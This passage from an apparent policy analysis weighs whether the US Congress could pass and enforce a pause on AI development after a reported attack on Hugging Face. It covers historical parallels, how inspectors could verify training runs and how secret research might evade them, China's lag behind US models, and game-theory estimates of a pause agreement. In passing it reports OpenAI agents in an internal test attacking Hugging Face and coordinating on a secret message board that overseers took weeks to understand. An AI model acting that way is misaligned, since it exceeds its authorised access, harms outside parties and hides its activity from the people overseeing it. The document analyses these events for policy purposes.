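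Kingdon noted that a proposal may not advance until there is a new government or a shift of power in Congress. The midterm elections gave Democrats control of the committees from January, so they will be able to hold hearings and votes, but Trump can still veto whatever they pass.

### Does Washington set partisanship aside in a crisis?

The Democratic aide who told Curi that the parties can cooperate in a real crisis cited COVID and 2008. In March 2020 the Senate approved about $2.2 trillion in pandemic relief by 96 votes to none, and the 2008 bank rescue also needed votes from both parties. But in each case Congress was spending money to support people and companies. Most Republicans later voted against regulating the banks, and a year into the pandemic a second large relief law passed without a single Republican vote. The aide's examples therefore suggest that Congress would quickly pay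 for repairs and cyber defence after an AI disaster, but they are little evidence about whether it would regulate AI companies.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act would have been a better example for the aide to use. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in December 2001, a Senate bill to regulate auditors moved slowly, and President Bush preferred a milder version. A committee had just approved the bill when the telephone company WorldCom admitted to a $3.8 billion fraud on 25 June 2002. Bush signed the act 35 days after that admission, following votes of 423 to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. It imposed real regulation on powerful companies, and Bush accepted it reluctantly because opposing it had become too politically damaging.

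Congress also acted only after the second scandal, when a finished bill was waiting. If AI follows this course, the Hugging Face attack could be the first scandal, as Enron was, and Congress could pass the Kill Switch Act or a rival bill soon after something worse. But Republicans would first have to believe that the public blamed the companies, and many Republican voters had grown friendlier to AI by October.

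### Acting before or after a disaster

The strongest argument for legislating early is that laws written after a disaster are rarely well considered. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act almost three years before the 9/11 Commission explained what had gone wrong. At the 2001 hearing, Jerrold Nadler, a New York Democrat whose district included the World Trade Center, asked for a week or two more to read the bill. He recalled that after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Congress had used an anti-terrorism law to tighten immigration rules, although the bomber was American. By 2005, some senators openly resented the haste of 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Life for Patriot Act Is No Bush Win*.

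Legislating before a disaster also lets more people take part. Universities, small companies and civil liberties groups can read a bill and object to it in an ordinary year, but would hardly have time in the week after a blackout. Nobody could legislate after human extinction, and Sanders' case rests largely on risks of that kind.

People who would rather wait to regulate AI can point to Three Mile Island. Nuclear power had a specialised regulator and detailed rules before the accident, but they gave too little protection against it. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, too many people depend on the technology for change to be easy. Legislators drafting an AI law in 2024 would probably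 have concentrated on chatbots and written little that applied to 1,200 agents sharing a secret message board.

The case for postponing every AI law until the harm is understood depends on somebody investigating before Congress acts, as the Kemeny Commission did before most of the new nuclear rules. But legislators tend not to wait for an investigation after the most frightening disasters, so postponing could lead Congress to pass a law before anybody understands the harm.

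The two positions conflict less over laws that would be useful whatever the first disaster turned out to be, such as a duty to report incidents and preserve records, or an independent body with the power to investigate. These measures would supply the knowledge that cautious legislators want to wait for. A clear procedure for shutting down a dangerous model would address Lieu's complaint about improvisation. The positions conflict more over permanent bans and detailed technical standards, which depend much more on guessing correctly which systems will be dangerous.

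Congress could also pass emergency powers with an expiry date, as it did in the Patriot Act in 2001. Because those powers were due to expire, the Senate seriously debated them in December 2005. The law that followed in March 2006 added some safeguards but made most of the expiring powers permanent. By then the government was collecting phone records in bulk without the knowledge of the public or most members of Congress.

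## Whether a pause could be enforced, and what it would cost

If Congress passed a pause, someone would have to check that companies obeyed it. A pause could cover the public release of new models, the training of larger models, the further training of existing ones, or a company's internal use of its own models, and some of these would be far easier to check than others.

A ban on releases would be the easiest to enforce, because a company has to show customers what it is selling. The company might still replace an approved model with a stronger one under the same name, so an inspector could keep a copy of the approved version and compare its answers with the ones customers get. But a ban on releases alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test.

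Training a much larger model takes thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months in data centres that are hard to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who count the chips and re-run a piece of work to confirm that it happened as declared. For a training run, this could work as follows:

1. The company saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, along with the data it used in between.
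2. The inspector picks an interval at random and repeats the training from the earlier copy.
3. The inspector compares the result with the later copy. A large difference suggests that the company did something else.

The two results may differ slightly even if the company is honest, because chips working in parallel can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines ways to control similar variation when a finished model answers requests. Re-running also covers only the chips an inspector knows about, so someone has to count all the chips.

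Further training is harder to check. During reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers, so the data centre may seem to be serving customers when seen from outside. A pause that banned only larger models would also push companies towards this kind of training. Kaplan gave this warning about OpenAI's proposed limit. An inspector could test each model regularly and investigate any unexplained improvement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists this as one of 28 methods.

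Internal use is the hardest to see. Anthropic recently promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Only someone with access to the company's records could confirm that it had waited. Scher suggests stationing full-time auditors inside AI companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began doing at nuclear plants in 1978. Even that might not be enough, since OpenAI had all its records and still took weeks to understand what its agents were doing before they attacked Hugging Face.

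### Why chips are easier to track than research

A company that wanted to break the pause secretly would probably work on better software instead of a giant training run. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, cites a study of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with computing power equivalent to fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips, or about 10^21 operations. That number of operations is one ten-thousandth of the threshold in Sanders' bill, and eight H100s fit in a single server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

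Better software would also gradually weaken a limit on computing power. If it cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after four years a developer could stay just under Sanders' threshold and still build a model that would have needed 81 times as much computing at the start.

Secret research would be slow, though. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster, which inspectors are more likely to notice. Scher estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and guesses that criminal penalties would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Automation could make secret research easier or harder. An AI researcher can be copied and is easier to hide than a human, but inspectors could watch it constantly without violating anyone's privacy.

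Strict enforcement would also restrict civil liberties. Scher's list includes search warrants, sting operations, software that monitors employees, and official review of research before publication. American courts are very reluctant to allow that last measure. Rewards for whistleblowers would intrude much less. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

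Within the United States, a pause on large training runs looks enforceable. A handful of companies do them, in buildings the government can inspect, and their employees have shown they will speak up. Some of the underlying research would continue despite a ban, and the government would have to keep lowering the computing threshold to compensate.

### Models that people have already downloaded

Open-weight models are the only one of Curi's three obstacles that no law can remove. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, soon after its release in June. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks. People who have downloaded GLM-5.2 would still have it during a pause, and they could keep making it more capable by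 giving it better tools.

A pause could still keep them from getting stronger models. On a wider set of those attack tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. A month later, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it also performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

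Epoch AI, a research group, found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If that pattern has held, anyone will be able to download models next January that are about as capable as those the leading companies were selling in September. Every month without a pause therefore adds to the capabilities that nobody can withdraw from the public. But the strongest open-weight models come from China, so an American pause would stop these releases only to the extent that Chinese developers depend on American models.

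### How much the economy depends on AI

Curi also listed the economy as an obstacle. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. That is about 1% of annual US economic output. In late November the Bank of England warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. Financing is circular when, for instance, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. The Bank also said that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

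Investors were already nervous. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. The main index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors worried, among other things, that the Democrats' election victory would slow the building of data centres. A legal pause would probably make shares fall further, and because of the borrowing, lenders would lose money as well as shareholders.

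However, a pause on development would leave existing products on sale, so the companies would keep most of their current revenue and lose some of the growth that investors have paid for in advance. OpenAI would still need data centres to serve the 1.2 billion people who use its products each week. The Bank's warning can also support acting early, because if the companies are eventually going to disappoint investors, the damage will be greater after several more years of borrowing. Lenders could plan more easily for a pause with a known end date than for Sanders' pause, which has none.

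Besides affecting share prices, a pause would delay any treatments that a stronger model might help discover, as well as better security tools. If Anthropic and OpenAI had paused a year earlier, the public would probably have had no warning of the weaknesses in internet cryptography, although attackers would also have had weaker models to find them with.

### Whether Congress has the expertise

Congress has few technical staff. In 1995 it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science since the 1970s. It can still ask the Congressional Research Service for background, and the Government Accountability Office has had a dedicated science and technology team since 2019. But CAISI, which can test a new model within weeks, is part of the Commerce Department, which answers to the president.

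This lack of expertise is a smaller obstacle to passing a pause than to most other AI laws. A legislator can understand a halt above a fixed amount of computing without knowing how to audit a model. Most of the technical work would fall to whoever enforced the halt and decided when to end it. Under Sanders' bill, that would be a new department, which would have to compete with AI companies for a small group of specialists.

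### How far China trails

Most American opponents of a pause mention China first. If the United States paused alone, Chinese companies could catch up and then take the lead. How soon they could do so depends largely on how far behind they are.

CAISI judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in December 2025. In April, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. Using a different index, Epoch AI found that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14.

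China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a very different impression in October, putting the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. That figure compares test scores, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of school mathematics problems and the best American model scored 100%, but on rewriting programs in another computer language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and the best American model 80%. Measuring the lead in months is therefore more useful for judging a pause, but those estimates compare only models that companies have released or allowed the government to test. American companies have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead may be longer.

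American policy is also slowing Chinese developers. Chinese companies could not import advanced AI chips, so they rented them abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have also tightened their defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that the two measures were delaying Chinese models such as GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described methods that Chinese developers had long relied on.

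### Illustration: how long the American lead would last

Suppose American companies lead by *L* months and stop completely, while their rivals advance at *r* times the earlier American pace. The rivals catch up after

*L* / *r* months

If *L* is six months, based on CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, the lead lasts six months when rivals match the earlier American pace (*r* = 1) and 12 months when they move at half that pace (*r* = 0.5).

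The effect of the chip rule gives some support to the lower value. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That is one company's estimate of a worst case, and the time between releases is only a rough guide to progress. With CAISI's earlier estimate of eight months for *L*, the lead would last eight or 16 months.

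The formula assumes that rivals move at a constant pace, but they would probably slow down as they approached a leader that had stopped, because there would be less left to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, includes this slowdown in a model of a race between two countries. It starts with a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up. To fit those numbers, about 81% of the follower's initial progress has to come from the leader's work, but nobody has measured the true share. The follower also has much less computing power than the leader. If it had equal computing power, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

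The United States could therefore pause alone for about six months with little risk of losing its lead, and perhaps for a year if the chip rule works. A pause that lasted until a new department was fully staffed could easily run longer than a year.

### What a pause would buy

Amodei thinks a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety, Reuters reported. Outside evaluators could also work more thoroughly than the three researchers who had six days to investigate OpenAI's runaway agents. Banks and water utilities could move to newer cryptography before stronger models made the old kind riskier to rely on. More generally, most institutions cannot keep up with the present pace of AI development, as Leicht and Singer point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026).

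In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe was 80% if both countries raced, 29% if only the leader paused for 12 months, and 27% if both did. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's assumption that full-speed development carries a 75% risk, far above the 12% chance of catastrophe by 2030 in the survey of 272 researchers. They also depend on the assumption that the first country to finish can protect the world from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month pause by both countries was 79% instead of 7%. In that case, a pause helps little unless the slower country also makes its AI safe.

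One common objection is that progress would jump once a pause ended. Companies would keep installing chips during the pause and could use all of them as soon as it ended. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After a 12-month pause, research would therefore restart at twice its earlier speed. At full speed, progress from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months in the model. By these figures, a 12-month pause at the start of that period would delay its end by only about five months.

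Supporters can reply that safety research done during the pause would still be useful afterwards. In the same model, a year of this research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds, though Gan chose that rate to match the AI Futures Project's scenario. A better reply is that the law could also limit the number of new chips, or let companies resume in steps, which would make the jump much smaller. Limiting chips would harm the economy more, however, because it would halt construction that a pause on training alone would not.

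Opponents also argue that development would move abroad. Researchers can emigrate, and a company can train a model in another country. But only a few manufacturers make the most advanced chips, so the United States and its allies could restrict where new ones go. That would hinder a company that tried to leave, but it would not stop China from using the chips it already has or makes itself.

### An agreement with China

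Supporters of a pause therefore usually want an international agreement, and by December Amodei had moved closer to their position. In November he had called a pause infeasible and undesirable. On 6 December he wrote that the American industry should not pause alone, but that the world should adopt a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China" if it could. He thought the chances were "very low" but that it was worth trying, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026).

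China has neither accepted nor rejected the idea. In September its foreign ministry criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in response to the companies' calls for a slowdown, Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reported. Its answer to Amodei was milder. When a reporter asked on 8 December whether China would agree to a coordinated pause, the spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that China supported talks on AI safety at the United Nations and a global framework with broad consensus, according to Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026) ("Does China support countries working together to discuss mechanisms for pausing AI development?").

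The US and Chinese governments have taken some small steps. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that, after a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged coordination on AI safety but Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they still agreed to establish some basic safeguards. Trump is currently at least as large an obstacle to a treaty as China is.

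The chip rule, which took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, could help or hinder an agreement. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to slow China's progress to get a mutual deal. On this view, the rule gives the United States something to bargain with. But it also gives China a stronger reason to build its own chips and data centres, which foreign inspectors would find harder to count than Nvidia chips rented in another country.

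An agreement does not require the two countries to trust each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and brakes that each side can enforce. Gan calculated how good the inspections would have to be. In Gan's example, a country gets a value of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If the other side catches it in time, both go back to racing. With a probability *P* of getting caught in time, cheating is worth

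3.2 − 2.2*P*

This falls to 2.5, the value of complying, when *P* reaches about 32%. A one-in-three chance that inspectors would catch a cheat in time could therefore be enough to make cheating worth less than complying. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, which many governments would find unacceptable.

Inspections also have to get faster as the pause goes on, because a secret project needs less time to reach the leader's level as both countries add chips. In Gan's model it needs 12 months at the start, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. After about 19 months, inspections fast enough to catch it in time cost more than the agreement is worth to either country. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months, but if they cost twice as much, it could never begin. The model's values are invented, so the dates mean little,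 but the underlying problem is real and is another reason to limit chips as well as training. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause with declared computing power and audited data centres, which would need much cheaper inspections or a cap on chips to last that long.

Amodei considers a looser outcome more realistic, in which democracies slow their own companies and restrict exports to China, and China limits its development because powerful AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule. This would not require a treaty or inspectors in Chinese data centres. But neither side would know how much the other had held back, and each would have reason to suspect that it was the only one slowing down.
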